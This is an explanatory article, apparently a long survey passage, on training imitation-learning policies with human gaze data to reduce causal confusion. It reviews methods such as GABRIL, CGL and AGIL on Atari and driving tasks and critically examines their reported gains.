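# Training AI on where people look: human gaze and attention data as a signal beyond actions

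## What gaze data records and how it becomes a training signal

Imitation learning records a person doing a task, such as driving a car, playing a video game or steering a robot arm, then trains a neural network, called a policy, to produce the action the person took in each situation. The simplest version, behavior cloning, is supervised learning on pairs of an observation (usually a camera image) and the human action that went with it. Training reduces the difference between the predicted action and the recorded one.

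In gaze supervision, an eye tracker records where a person looks during a task, and a network learns from that record as well as from the person's actions. Researchers have tried this in games, driving, robot manipulation and the reading of medical scans. Some instead ask people to mark the important parts of an image by hand. They hope the network will learn to rely on the same evidence people relied on, and therefore cope better when conditions change. This is plausible but far from guaranteed. The training could help for less interesting reasons, or it could change only the "attention" map that the network displays.

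### One action, many possible reasons

Gaze data could help behavior cloning because an action rarely reveals the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two networks of identical design learn from the same driving. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the training data well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only as a result of braking, nothing triggers the network to start braking.

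This is causal confusion, in which a model predicts the demonstrator's action from a feature that accompanies the action in the training data but does not cause it. Here that feature, called a confounder, is the light.

Accuracy on held-out data, the usual check in machine learning, does not catch the mistake, because a human is still driving in those recordings and the light still comes on with the brake. The correlation breaks only when the network drives. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted held-out moves better than the network without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite another group's driving results, in which a network given the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than an otherwise identical network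 (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

One remedy is to experiment. Switching the light on and off while watching the expert soon shows that the light does not affect the expert's braking. De Haan and colleagues built a method around such interventions, but *n* features give 2ⁿ candidate sets of causes, and choosing among them requires either an expert available to query or trial runs in the environment. The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that learn a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any fix works for another.

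Gaze might supply some of the same information at no extra effort to the expert. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, state the assumption behind this exactly. Divide whatever shapes the observation *o* into causes *s* and confounders *t*, and write do(*s*, *t*) for setting them deliberately. A policy π is robust to the confounders if, for any *s*, *t* and *t′*,

$$P(\pi(o) \mid do(s,t)) = P(\pi(o) \mid do(s,t')).$$

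In words, altering the confounders never alters what the policy does. The assumption is that human gaze *g* already behaves this way:

$$P(g \mid do(s,t)) = P(g \mid do(s,t')).$$

In the car, toggling the dashboard light would not move the driver's eyes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that this assumption fails whenever a confounder distracts the expert, and a dashboard light can easily draw a glance. They also point out that robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a policy that always outputs the same action is robust.

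### What an eye tracker measures, and what it misses

Eyes rest on one place for a few tenths of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade). A saccade lasts tens of milliseconds, according to *The visual system does not operate like a camera*. The boundary between the two is partly convention. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* (Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found a wide variety of definitions. In *Is human classification by experienced untrained observers a gold standard*, the mean fixation duration in one set of data ranged from 273 to 351 milliseconds, depending on who coded it. This is less of a problem for training than it sounds, because a method can pool the raw gaze points without sorting them into fixations and saccades. Long fixations then count for more because they contribute more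 points.

Measurement error matters more. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy (how close the reported gaze is to the true gaze), precision (how well repeated measurements agree while the eye stays still) and data loss (expected samples that never arrive). It gives an accuracy of about 0.5° of visual angle for ordinary video-based laboratory trackers, and quotes manufacturer's figures of 1.8° and 4.6° for two models of eye-tracking glasses. Half a degree is about 5 millimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away, which is harmless for most purposes. But 4.6° at a distance of 20 meters is 1.6 meters, enough to record a driver as looking at a parked car when the driver was looking at the pedestrian beside it.

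An eye tracker measures which way the eyes point. Even with better hardware, it would miss things people use without looking at them and record things they look at but don't use.

Drivers routinely use information they aren't looking at directly. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, reviewed 60 papers and found that people monitor road edges, traffic signs and malfunctioning lights with peripheral vision. Steering also requires covert attention, which means attending to something without turning the eyes to it, because every saccade takes time and drivers can't look at each relevant target in turn (*Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention*). Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, describe a driver who glances over one shoulder to check for overtaking traffic and happens to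 fixate the guardrail, so the record shows a look at the guardrail. In another example, a driver approaches a junction, glances right, and fixates a cyclist who is leaving it. The cyclist has no bearing on the driver's path. The driver was checking for cars with right of way and saw that there were none. A network trained on this glance would wrongly learn that the cyclist mattered.

A famous radiology experiment showed that people can look at something without using what they see. Researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lung nodule, into a set of CT images and asked 24 radiologists to search for nodules. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) recounts that 20 of them missed the gorilla. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

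Gaze data can therefore include regions the person wasn't attending to and omit regions they were. The omissions are probably worse for training, because a loss that increases the model's attention to fixated regions reduces its attention to everything else, including anything the person was tracking in their peripheral vision.

### Marks made by hand

Asking people to mark the important regions avoids the tracker and its noise, but it also asks them a different question. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, call gaze a first-order physiological signal and hand marks a second-order product of conscious intent. A mark shows what a person believes mattered and can express with a mouse. It leaves out the searching, and it leaves out any cue the person used without noticing. (Gaze depends on the question too. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer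 Vision Models* (2023) uses separate attention maps for people classifying an image and for people explaining the classification as if to a young child.)

Dowling and colleagues then compared gaze maps and hand marks on detecting fake or altered irises, such as printouts and glass eyes. They kept the network design and loss the same, changed only the map, and tested each network on a type of attack absent from its training data. With the detector set to reject 1% of genuine eyes, the network trained without a map missed 78% of these unfamiliar attacks on average. Gaze maps lowered that rate by 8 to 11 percentage points. Hand marks raised it by 1 to 2.5 points, and outlines of the iris from a segmentation program, which contain no human judgment about the case, raised it by about 1. Blurring the hand marks until they were as diffuse as the gaze maps made no real difference, so the spread of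 the map can't fully explain the results. But on printouts of irises with textured contact lenses, every version of the gaze map made detection worse, by 8 to 22 points.

### From gaze points to a distribution over patches

A gaze point is a pair of coordinates, which must be converted to the shape of a network's attention before the network can use it. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of robot demonstrations with gaze, describes the two steps of this conversion in full.

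The first step is to place a small Gaussian bump on the image at each gaze point and add up the bumps over a short window of time, which gives a heatmap *H*(*x*, *y*). The width of the bump allows for tracker error and the size of the fovea, the small central part of the retina responsible for sharp vision. A common width is 1° of visual angle, which was 21 pixels in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. The choice of time window also matters, and GABRIL's gaze mask uses points from both earlier and later frames.

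Second, cut the image into the same grid of square patches that the network uses, add up the heat in each patch, and divide by the total:

$$G_j = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in \text{patch } j} H(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} H(x,y)}$$

The numbers *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on add up to 1 and form a human attention map, which shows the share of gaze that fell on each patch. The attention weights in a transformer, the design behind most current vision and language models, also add up to 1 across patches, so the two can be compared directly.

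### Where the signal enters

Gaze data can enter a network's training at four points, and the choice of point determines what the network will need when the person and the eye tracker are no longer available.

Gaze can be an extra input. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) draws a crosshair on the robot's camera image at the point of gaze. In deployment no person is looking, so the system has to predict where the crosshair should go. Gaze can also be a mask. Multiplying the image by the gaze heatmap darkens the regions nobody looked at. This is the most drastic option, since the network can't use the information in those regions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe a method, AGIL, that softens the effect by running the full image and the masked image through parallel pathways and averaging the results. A mask also requires predicted gaze in deployment.

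The remaining options need no gaze after training. One is to give the network an extra output that predicts the gaze point along with the action, as GRIL does for flying drones. The weakness is that the network may learn to predict the gaze point without using it to choose the action. Another option is an attention-alignment loss, a training penalty on the difference between the human attention map and a model attention map, which is a similar grid of weights computed from the network's internals. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) sorts earlier work in a similar way. It treats this loss as closely related to a method that uses gaze to control dropout, the random switching-off of units during training.

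*Gaze Prompts* offers a rare comparison between two of these routes. Its policy succeeded in 72% of attempts with the crosshair and 58% without it at test time, close to the 60% for a version trained with an alignment loss. Much of the policy's advantage may therefore come from the live gaze cue. But with 50 attempts, the 14-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors, and a policy trained only on images with a crosshair may do worse without one simply because the images are unfamiliar.

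### A worked example

The usual alignment loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. For a human map *G* and a model map *S*,

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, S) = \sum_j G_j \ln \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}(G \,\|\, S)$ is zero when the maps G and S agree and grows as they differ. Pani and colleagues add it to the ordinary imitation loss, so the network minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{action} + \lambda D_{KL}(G \,\|\, S)$, where λ sets the weight of the gaze term.

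Go back to the car and cut the image into just four patches. These numbers are invented.

| Patch | Human map | Pedestrian model | Brake-light model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Road | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dashboard light | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Divergence from the human map | | 0.085 | 1.334 |

For the pedestrian model the sum is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10), or 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.035 − 0.035 = 0.085. For the brake-light model it is 1.362 + 0.139 − 0.132 − 0.035 = 1.334. Both models might predict the driver's braking perfectly and so have the same imitation loss, but the brake-light model's alignment loss is almost 16 times as large.

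Nearly all of the brake-light model's 1.334 penalty, though, comes from having too little weight on the pedestrian patch, and the light's own term is negative. The formula multiplies each patch's term by the human share, so it penalizes too little weight on what people looked at much more than extra weight on what they ignored. Moving 0.05 of the pedestrian model's weight from the sky to the dashboard light gives the light three times its human share but raises the divergence only from 0.085 to 0.100. A network may need very little attention to read the light, since it is either on or off. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the network relies on what people looked at, because it can match the map and still use other evidence.

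### The case for supervising the process

The argument for using signals of this kind extends beyond driving. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) observe that machine learning mostly uses the products of human thought (text, labels, preferences and movements). A system can reproduce these products through a shortcut and then fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers propose process supervision, a term from language-model research for training on the steps toward an answer as well as the answer. They want to get those steps from brain recordings and rich behavioral data, including gaze. The approach is most appealing where people can't easily explain what they do, as in avoiding an accident, or where the hidden state is itself of interest, as with intent or deceit.

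The writer Gwern had described a related idea by 2018 in "WBE and DRL: a Middle Way of Imitation Learning". WBE stands for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, and DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward. In the "brain imitation learning" directory, Gwern lists eye-tracking datasets from Atari games alongside brain-scan studies.

In 2024 the evidence was encouraging for vision but thin for everything else. Mineault and colleagues cite vision models that learned to match the parts of images people had clicked on as important. Those models relied less on brittle fine-grained features and better resisted some deliberately corrupted images. But an attempt to fine-tune language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions found no effect, perhaps for lack of data. Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration of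 brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, November 2026) tests gaze as process supervision more directly. The researchers recorded 7,109 trials of people reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded images. A large model turned each trial into written reasoning with every step tied to a point in the image, and a smaller model trained on the results. When each human fixation had to have its own reasoning step, the smaller model answered 55.9% of test questions correctly. When the researchers shuffled the fixations, so that each image came with gaze from a different one, accuracy was 55.8%, but the match between the model's points and real human gaze fell from 1.04 bits per fixation to 0.01.

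Both figures were well below the 64.2% of a model trained without gaze. Gaze worked better as a hint that the annotating model could follow or ignore, which gave 65.3%. After a further round of training on correct answers, the hint and no-gaze versions tied at 68.8%. The hint version still pointed more accurately, with 84.1% of its points on or near the thing it was describing, against 79.8% without gaze, which helps anyone who wants to check the model's reasoning.

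### Telling the explanations apart

A network trained with gaze may outperform one trained without it because it uses better evidence, or because the gaze constraint acts as regularization. Any constraint that stops a network from fitting the accidents of its training set can raise its score, even if the constraint carries no information about the task. Sometimes gaze training changes only the model's attention map, not the evidence it uses. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) reports that the share of the model's ten most-attended patches falling within human gaze rose from 42% to 68% after training with a gaze loss. This confirms that the loss changed the map as intended, but not that the model's answers depend on those patches.

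A wrong-map control tests whether a gain comes from regularization rather than from where people looked. Researchers train a comparison model with the same loss but with random, shuffled, uniform or inverted maps. If it improves just as much, the content of the human map did not contribute to the score. Sarch and colleagues got this result for accuracy when they shuffled the fixations. The type of wrong map matters. People tend to look near the middle of a picture, so shuffled gaze may still carry a crude but useful hint that a uniform map lacks.

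The drop under shift is a model's score in familiar conditions minus its score in changed ones. Suppose the ordinary policy succeeds 80% of the time on familiar roads and 50% on new ones, while the gaze-trained policy succeeds 90% and 60% of the time. The gaze-trained policy is better on both, but each policy drops 30 points, so there is no sign that gaze training reduced reliance on the wrong cues. Scores of 82% and 70% for the gaze-trained policy would be much better evidence. The drop means little without the scores, since a policy that always fails has a drop of zero.

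The most direct test is to alter only the regions people did not attend to, for example by toggling the dashboard light or repainting the background, and see whether the output changes. This follows the definition of robustness in *GABRIL* almost word for word. The test doesn't depend on an attention map, so a network that has only learned to produce the right map will fail it. The experimenter has to choose the alterations carefully. If the driver was watching the road edge in peripheral vision, for example, a policy is correct to react when the edge disappears.

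## Atari games with a misleading cue on the screen

Atari games are convenient for testing whether gaze helps against causal confusion, because a researcher can add a confounder to the screen and measure how much it lowers the score. The standard confounder, from de Haan and colleagues, is an icon showing the player's previous action. People tend to hold a joystick in one direction for many frames in a row, so in recorded play the icon usually matches the next action too, and a network can fit the recordings by copying it. When the network plays, the icon shows the network's own last action, so a network that copies it will mostly keep repeating its first action.

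Unaltered Atari games also contain misleading cues, such as the score display in Pong. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained a behavior-cloning policy on Pong and found that it used the score to predict the expert's moves. The policy performed poorly when they masked the score, while a policy trained with the score masked still worked when the score was visible.

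Researchers therefore usually report results separately for "normal" games and "confounded" games, which include the icon. A method that only regularizes should help in both, while one that steers the network toward the right evidence should help more when the icon is there.

### Methods before GABRIL

AGIL, a method from 2018, runs the full image and a gaze-masked copy through parallel pathways. The mask comes from a separate network that predicts where a player would look. *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Bera, Goecks and colleagues, 2021) reports that AGIL's published gains over behavior cloning ranged from 3.4% to 1,143.8%, depending on the game.

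But a second pathway also makes the network bigger, which may itself improve play. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, checked this by feeding the unfiltered image into both pathways, which keeps the extra size and removes the gaze. Saran and Short (2020), a longer version of the paper, lists the scores for each game. With 300 minutes of recorded play, AGIL beat behavior cloning by an average of 52.3% across 20 games, and the version without gaze beat behavior cloning by 28.4%. Yet the version without gaze outscored AGIL in 10 games and tied in one. AGIL's higher average is due in large part to a few games such as Venture, where it scored 330 against 43.

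Gaze-modulated dropout comes from driving research in 2019. It drops units in the network's early layers less often near the predicted gaze point than far from it. Like AGIL, it needs predicted gaze while the network plays.

Bera and colleagues built GRIL for a simulated drone that had to find a truck in a forest and fly to it. The network predicts the gaze point as a second output and was trained on 180 human flights. The drone reached the truck in 30.5% of test flights, against 16.8% for the same network without the gaze output. Collisions hardly changed (50.8% against 52.5%). The p-value, 0.0312, is the lowest their statistical test can produce with six training runs, so GRIL must have done better in all six. This makes the gain fairly convincing but doesn't explain it. Bera and colleagues describe the gaze loss as a regularizer, and they compared GRIL only with a network that had no gaze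 loss. A third network trained to predict false gaze points would have shown whether the real ones mattered.

The coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) of Saran and colleagues is an attention-alignment loss that uses KL divergence. It acts on the last convolutional layer, the last stage where this type of network still keeps a grid of image positions. Before building it, Saran and colleagues looked at agents that had learned six Atari games from reward alone. In every game, human gaze matched the attention of the agent trained on that game better than the attention of any agent trained on another game. So human gaze seems to mark regions that matter for playing well.

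CGL was meant to leave unwatched regions alone, since a player may use them without looking at them, but it does so only partly. The network's map passes through a softmax, a function that makes the weights add up to 1, so adding weight to the ball reduces the weight elsewhere.

### CGL's large averages

With 15 minutes of play, CGL beat behavior cloning in 19 of 20 games and scored 95% higher on average. That average is misleading because it depends heavily on Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200, a gain of 1,100%. Without that game, the mean gain falls to 42%. The median gain over all 20 games is still substantial, at about 47%.

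The figures for two other imitation methods are less reliable. Saran and colleagues report an average gain of 390% for T-REX, a method that infers a reward from ranked demonstrations. The largest contribution comes from Frostbite, where the T-REX score rose from 1 point to about 37, while behavior cloning scored over 1,600 in the same game.

Saran and colleagues also ran something close to a wrong-map control, replacing the gaze map with a map of whatever had just moved on the screen. They used a variant of behavior cloning that has to guess the demonstrator's actions from the frames. With 300 minutes of play, gaze improved scores by 343.6% on average and motion by 212.9%, and they conclude that gaze carries information beyond motion. But most of the gap comes from Centipede, where gaze multiplied the score by about 46 and motion by about 20. In the 16 other games for which both percentages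 exist, the average gain is 108% with either map, although gaze did better in some games and motion in others. Motion maps are informative because what moves in an Atari game is usually what matters, and a program can compute them without recording anyone's gaze.

Saran and colleagues then drew the previous action onto the frames as an icon and retrained everything. Behavior cloning lost 47.8% of its score on average, and CGL lost 34.0%. The per-game results are again less impressive. CGL lost a smaller share than behavior cloning in 11 games and a larger share in 8. Part of its advantage comes from Enduro, where its score rose from 4.2 without the icon to 8.3 with it, a 97.6% improvement even though both scores are close to zero. Without Enduro, the gap between the methods shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 6. They also report that CGL beat behavior cloning by 571% when both had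 trained with the icon. Most of that comes from Hero, where behavior cloning scored 110 points and CGL scored 10,038. Without Hero, the figure is 100%.

Another test helps show whether CGL changed only the displayed map. Saran and colleagues blurred the screen one small spot at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. In Breakout, a player's decisions depend on the ball, and the T-REX network's output did too, but only when the network was trained with gaze. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gaze loss did not make the network use both places the player was watching. Each result is a single example, but the test measures what the network used, which a picture of its activations can't do.

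### How GABRIL works

GABRIL (gaze-based regularization in imitation learning) is the most careful attempt on this testbed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded their own data because behavior cloning had done poorly in preliminary tests on the public dataset that Saran and colleagues used. They collected 1,160 minutes of play over 15 games, at 10 to 20 frames per second. They told players to look only at the monitor and discarded any episode in which a player was distracted or played below standard.

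The first step is to build a gaze mask for each frame. A player who has just looked at an enemy still remembers where it was, and a player's eyes often land on an object shortly before it matters. GABRIL therefore adds up gaze points from the frames before and after the current one:

$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal N\!\left([x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}],\; \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\right)$$

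Here (*x*, *y*) is the gaze point in a frame, and 𝒩 is a Gaussian bump centered on it. The parameter γ sets the width of the current frame's bump, while α makes bumps from other frames fainter and β makes them wider. For Atari, α is 0.7 and β is 0.99, so a gaze point five frames away, or a quarter to half a second, counts about 17% as much as the current one and is only slightly more spread out. Rescaling the sum to run from 0 to 1 gives the mask *g*. The mask can use future gaze because it is computed after the recording, and the finished policy does not require one.

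The second step extracts a model attention map from the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, one for each feature the network has learned to detect. GABRIL takes the absolute value of every activation, averages across the stack to get a single grid, applies a softmax, and enlarges the result to the size of the game image. Call the image encoder ψ and this whole procedure φ, so that the model's map for an image *o* is φ(ψ(*o*)). The gaze loss is the average squared difference between the two maps,

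$$\mathcal L_{GP} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_i \lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i\rVert_F^2,$$

over *N* frames of *M* pixels each. Training minimizes the behavior-cloning loss plus λ times this term, with λ = 10 for Atari. (The value means little by itself, because the gaze term is an average over about 7,000 pixels and so tends to be small.)

Squared error, unlike the KL divergence that CGL uses, directly penalizes a model for attending to a distraction. In the four-patch driving example, the brake-light model gave the dashboard light 0.70 of its weight, while the human gave it 0.05. The KL divergence did not penalize the model for the light, but with squared error the light contributes 0.4225 of the total of 0.795, more than half. A loss like GABRIL's therefore discourages activity wherever the player did not look, which helps if the place holds a confounder and hurts if it holds something the player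 was following in peripheral vision.

### A proof and the condition it needs

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that a policy trained this way can ignore confounders completely, but the proof depends on a condition that nobody would want to satisfy.

Start from their assumption that human gaze *g* does not change when the causes *s* stay fixed and the confounders go from *t* to *t′*. Split the policy into the encoder ψ, which turns the image into features, and an action predictor *f*, which turns the features into an action, so that π(*o*) = *f*(ψ(*o*)). Now suppose that φ recovers the human gaze map exactly, *g* = φ(ψ(*o*)), and that φ is invertible, which means that the features can be worked out from the gaze map as well as the other way round. Then ψ(*o*) = φ⁻¹(*g*), and the policy becomes π(*o*) = *f*(φ⁻¹(*g*)). The action is now a function of the gaze map and nothing else. Hence

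$$\begin{aligned} P(\pi(o) \mid do(s,t)) &= \int P\big(f(\phi^{-1}(g)) \mid g\big)\, p(g \mid do(s,t))\, dg \\ &= \int P\big(f(\phi^{-1}(g)) \mid g\big)\, p(g \mid do(s,t'))\, dg = P(\pi(o) \mid do(s,t')). \end{aligned}$$

The middle step uses the assumption about gaze, and the result is exactly the definition of robustness.

The only input to a policy of this kind is where the player looked. In Breakout the player mostly watches the ball, so the gaze map gives a rough position for the ball. Which way to move the paddle also depends on where the paddle is, and the map may not show that. Two screens with the same gaze map can require opposite actions, but this policy would have to treat them alike.

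Banayeeanzade and colleagues recognize this and give up invertibility in practice, because they want features that predict gaze and also contain whatever else good play requires. Averaging over the stack of grids isn't invertible, since many different sets of features produce the same average. But once the features can contain more than gaze, the proof no longer rules out that they include the icon. The proposition is a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works has to come from the scores.

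### Results on 15 games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained 8 networks for each game and method, each from a different random seed, and evaluated each network with 100 further seeds. They did this for both the normal and the confounded games. They measured each method by its percentage gain over behavior cloning in the same game, averaged over games.

OREO, Park and colleagues' method, is the most useful comparison because it uses no gaze data. It first trains a separate network to sort image regions into up to 512 visual types, which tend to correspond to objects such as paddles, enemies or score digits. While the policy trains, OREO repeatedly hides a random half of these types so that the policy can't come to depend on any one object. In Park and colleagues' own tests, on 27 confounded games with recordings from a trained AI player, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% of human level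 to 105.6%. Randomly dropping blocks of the network's features, without regard to objects, raised it to 91.7%, so ordinary regularization could achieve more than half of OREO's gain.

The last column of the table shows each method's drop in score under shift as a share of its score in the normal game, averaged over the 15 games. These figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Human gaze? | Gain, normal games | Gain, confounded games | Score lost with the icon |
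|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | no | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| OREO | no | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| CGL | yes | 1.4% | 0.8% | 30% |
| AGIL | yes | 3.5% | 8.0% | 26% |
| GRIL | yes | 5.2% | 12.8% | 25% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | yes | 9.6% | 17.9% | 25% |
| GABRIL | yes | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |

In normal games, GABRIL, which uses gaze, tied with OREO, which hides objects at random. With the icon on the screen, GABRIL's advantage over behavior cloning doubled, while OREO's didn't grow. Adding the icon also cost every gaze method except CGL a smaller share of its score than it cost behavior cloning, and GABRIL lost a smaller share in 13 of the 15 games. Regularization alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, so it's decent evidence that something in the gaze maps steered the networks away from the icon.

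GABRIL still lost 61% of its score in Demon Attack and 47% in Phoenix, whereas a fully robust policy would lose nothing. The two conditions also used separately trained networks, so the last column measures how much score is lost when the icon is in the training data. A more direct test would take one trained network, change only the icon on the screen, and count how often the action changes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues don't report such a test.

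Gaze did not help in every game. GABRIL scored slightly below behavior cloning in the normal versions of Assault, Enduro and Road Runner, and about the same in the confounded versions of Road Runner (9,166 against 9,177) and Up'n Down (4,274 against 4,270). Gaze can still help in confounded Road Runner, where gaze-modulated dropout reached 15,600. OREO beat GABRIL in 6 of the 15 confounded games, including Road Runner and Up'n Down. Combining GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout produced the best average gains in the comparison, 22.7% in normal games and 32.7% in confounded ones.

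This combination probably explains the abstract's claim that GABRIL's improvement over behavior cloning is "around 179% more" than that of other baselines. GABRIL's gain would have to be 2.79 times its rival's, and no obvious pair of entries in the tables has that ratio. But the combined method's gain was 1.75 times that of the best method without GABRIL in normal games (22.7% against OREO's 13.0%) and 1.83 times in confounded games (32.7% against 17.9% for gaze-modulated dropout alone), which averages to 1.79. If the figure came from this average, the abstract should have said 79% more and attributed the gain to GABRIL plus another gaze method. GABRIL alone gained about 51% more than its nearest rival in confounded games, and in normal games it tied.

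CGL's much smaller gain is harder to explain. In its inventors' tests, it averaged about 100% in confounded games, even without Hero, compared with 0.8% here. Part of the reason may be that the KL divergence tolerates extra weight on distractions. But the recordings, players and tuning also differed, and CGL's inventors warned that it needs a lot of tuning. Nobody has separated the effects of these possible causes.

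### Could the players see the icon?

GABRIL assumes that players would look at the same places whatever the icon showed. The confounded games test that assumption only if the icon was on the screen while people played.

The players apparently didn't see the indicator while they were being recorded. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they added it "to the training images", and they describe a single set of recordings, which they seem to have used for both versions of each game. The players in the CGL data certainly didn't see one, because Saran and colleagues drew the past actions onto frames from an existing public dataset.

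If the icon was added to the stored images after the games were played, the players never saw it. The distribution of their gaze is then the same for every setting of the icon, so the assumption holds by construction, even for players who are easily distracted.

The experiment therefore answers a narrower question. It seems that a training loss can partly make a policy less reliant on a confounder when the gaze data is guaranteed to ignore that confounder. Whether human gaze ignores confounders in the first place remains open, since a driver, for example, sees the dashboard light come on. For most practical uses, that is the harder half of the problem.

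The missing experiment would be easy to run: show players the icon during play, record their gaze, and train on that data. Players might glance at the icon for a minute and then forget about it, in which case the assumption is nearly true and the results should hold up. But because the icon flickers with every move of the joystick, it might keep drawing their eyes, and the gaze mask would then teach the network to attend to the icon when it should ignore it. The normal games provide little evidence either way. Players of those games can see score displays of the sort that misled the Pong policy, and GABRIL did no better than OREO there, but nobody knows how much of either method's gain came from avoiding confounders.

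A second gap is that Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't include a wrong-map control, which would train the network on maps that don't match where the player was looking at that moment. In Park and colleagues' version of the confounded games, the icon is a number in the lower left corner. If GABRIL's icon also sits near an edge, a fixed blob over the middle of the screen might steer a network away from it about as well as real gaze does, without an eye tracker. Gaze shuffled between moments of the same game would be a stricter control, because it keeps a player's general habits and removes only the link to what is happening now. In Demon Attack and Seaquest, the two games where Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this, GABRIL still worked reasonably well with gaze for only 20% of the data, which makes such controls more important. The network may have learned from that fifth where players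 look in general, which would be impressive, or it may have needed only a rough hint.

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* introduces GRAIL, a later method that keeps such cues out in a different way, and applies it to Asterix, Seaquest and Freeway. GRAIL turns each frame into a list of facts about game objects, such as whether an enemy is close to the player's character, with a probability for each. It multiplies each probability by a gaze score. If 10% of the predicted gaze falls on the player's character and 60% on an enemy, a fact about the two of them gets a score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. The policy then applies logical rules to the weighted facts. The list would contain no fact about a planted icon, even if the player looked at it. However, someone has to write the vocabulary and the rules in advance, and a fact's weighted probability falls toward zero if the player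 follows the objects involved without looking at them.

### Confusion across time

Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes this as a problem in which a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

The icon is an easier version of this problem because it shows the previous action in a separate place, away from the ball and the enemies, where a map of the screen can exclude it. Normally that information has no separate location. A policy that sees several frames at once can tell from the paddle's movement that the last action was "left", and can copy it without any icon. The policy also has to watch the paddle in order to play, so even when gaze marks the right part of the screen, that part contains both the reason for the action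 and the shortcut.

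## Simulated driving: human gaze against maps made by a model

Causal confusion can arise in driving data without a planted icon. A camera on an ordinary street records traffic lights, parked cars, trees and shop signs, and in a small set of recordings some of these will coincide with braking or turning by chance. *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving network that stopped at a red light and set off again when the opposing traffic moved, although the light was still red. A person waiting there would look at the light at least now and then, so gaze could distinguish it from everything else that changes at a junction. Gaze is also cheap to record, since some cars that collect driving data already have cameras facing the driver.

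But gaze is an imperfect record of what a driver is attending to. Drivers also use peripheral vision, glance at irrelevant things such as guardrails, and check mirrors that the forward camera may not show. The usual datasets lose further detail. According to *From Scene to Object* (2026), they merge the eye-tracking points into one heatmap per scene, which no longer shows which object the driver was attending to. If a cyclist passes in front of a parked van, for example, the same highlighted area covers both.

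Simulators remove much of this trouble. For GABRIL's driving recordings, Banayeeanzade and colleagues sat people 65 centimeters from a single monitor and saved one forward view 60° wide. They applied the same rules against distraction as in the Atari recordings. Their gaze data is therefore cleaner than data recorded on a real road would be.

### A loss built from blurred copies

Biswas and colleagues started from Learning by Cheating (LBC), an existing network for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In LBC, a teacher network first learns to drive from a perfect overhead map of its surroundings. A student network then learns to copy the teacher from camera images, and only the student drives after training.

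Biswas and colleagues tested what the student relied on by blurring the image one spot at a time, much as Saran and colleagues had done with Atari networks. In one scene, the car had stopped at a red light and then failed to start when the light turned green. The student's output depended mostly on the base of the traffic light, which looks the same whichever color is lit.

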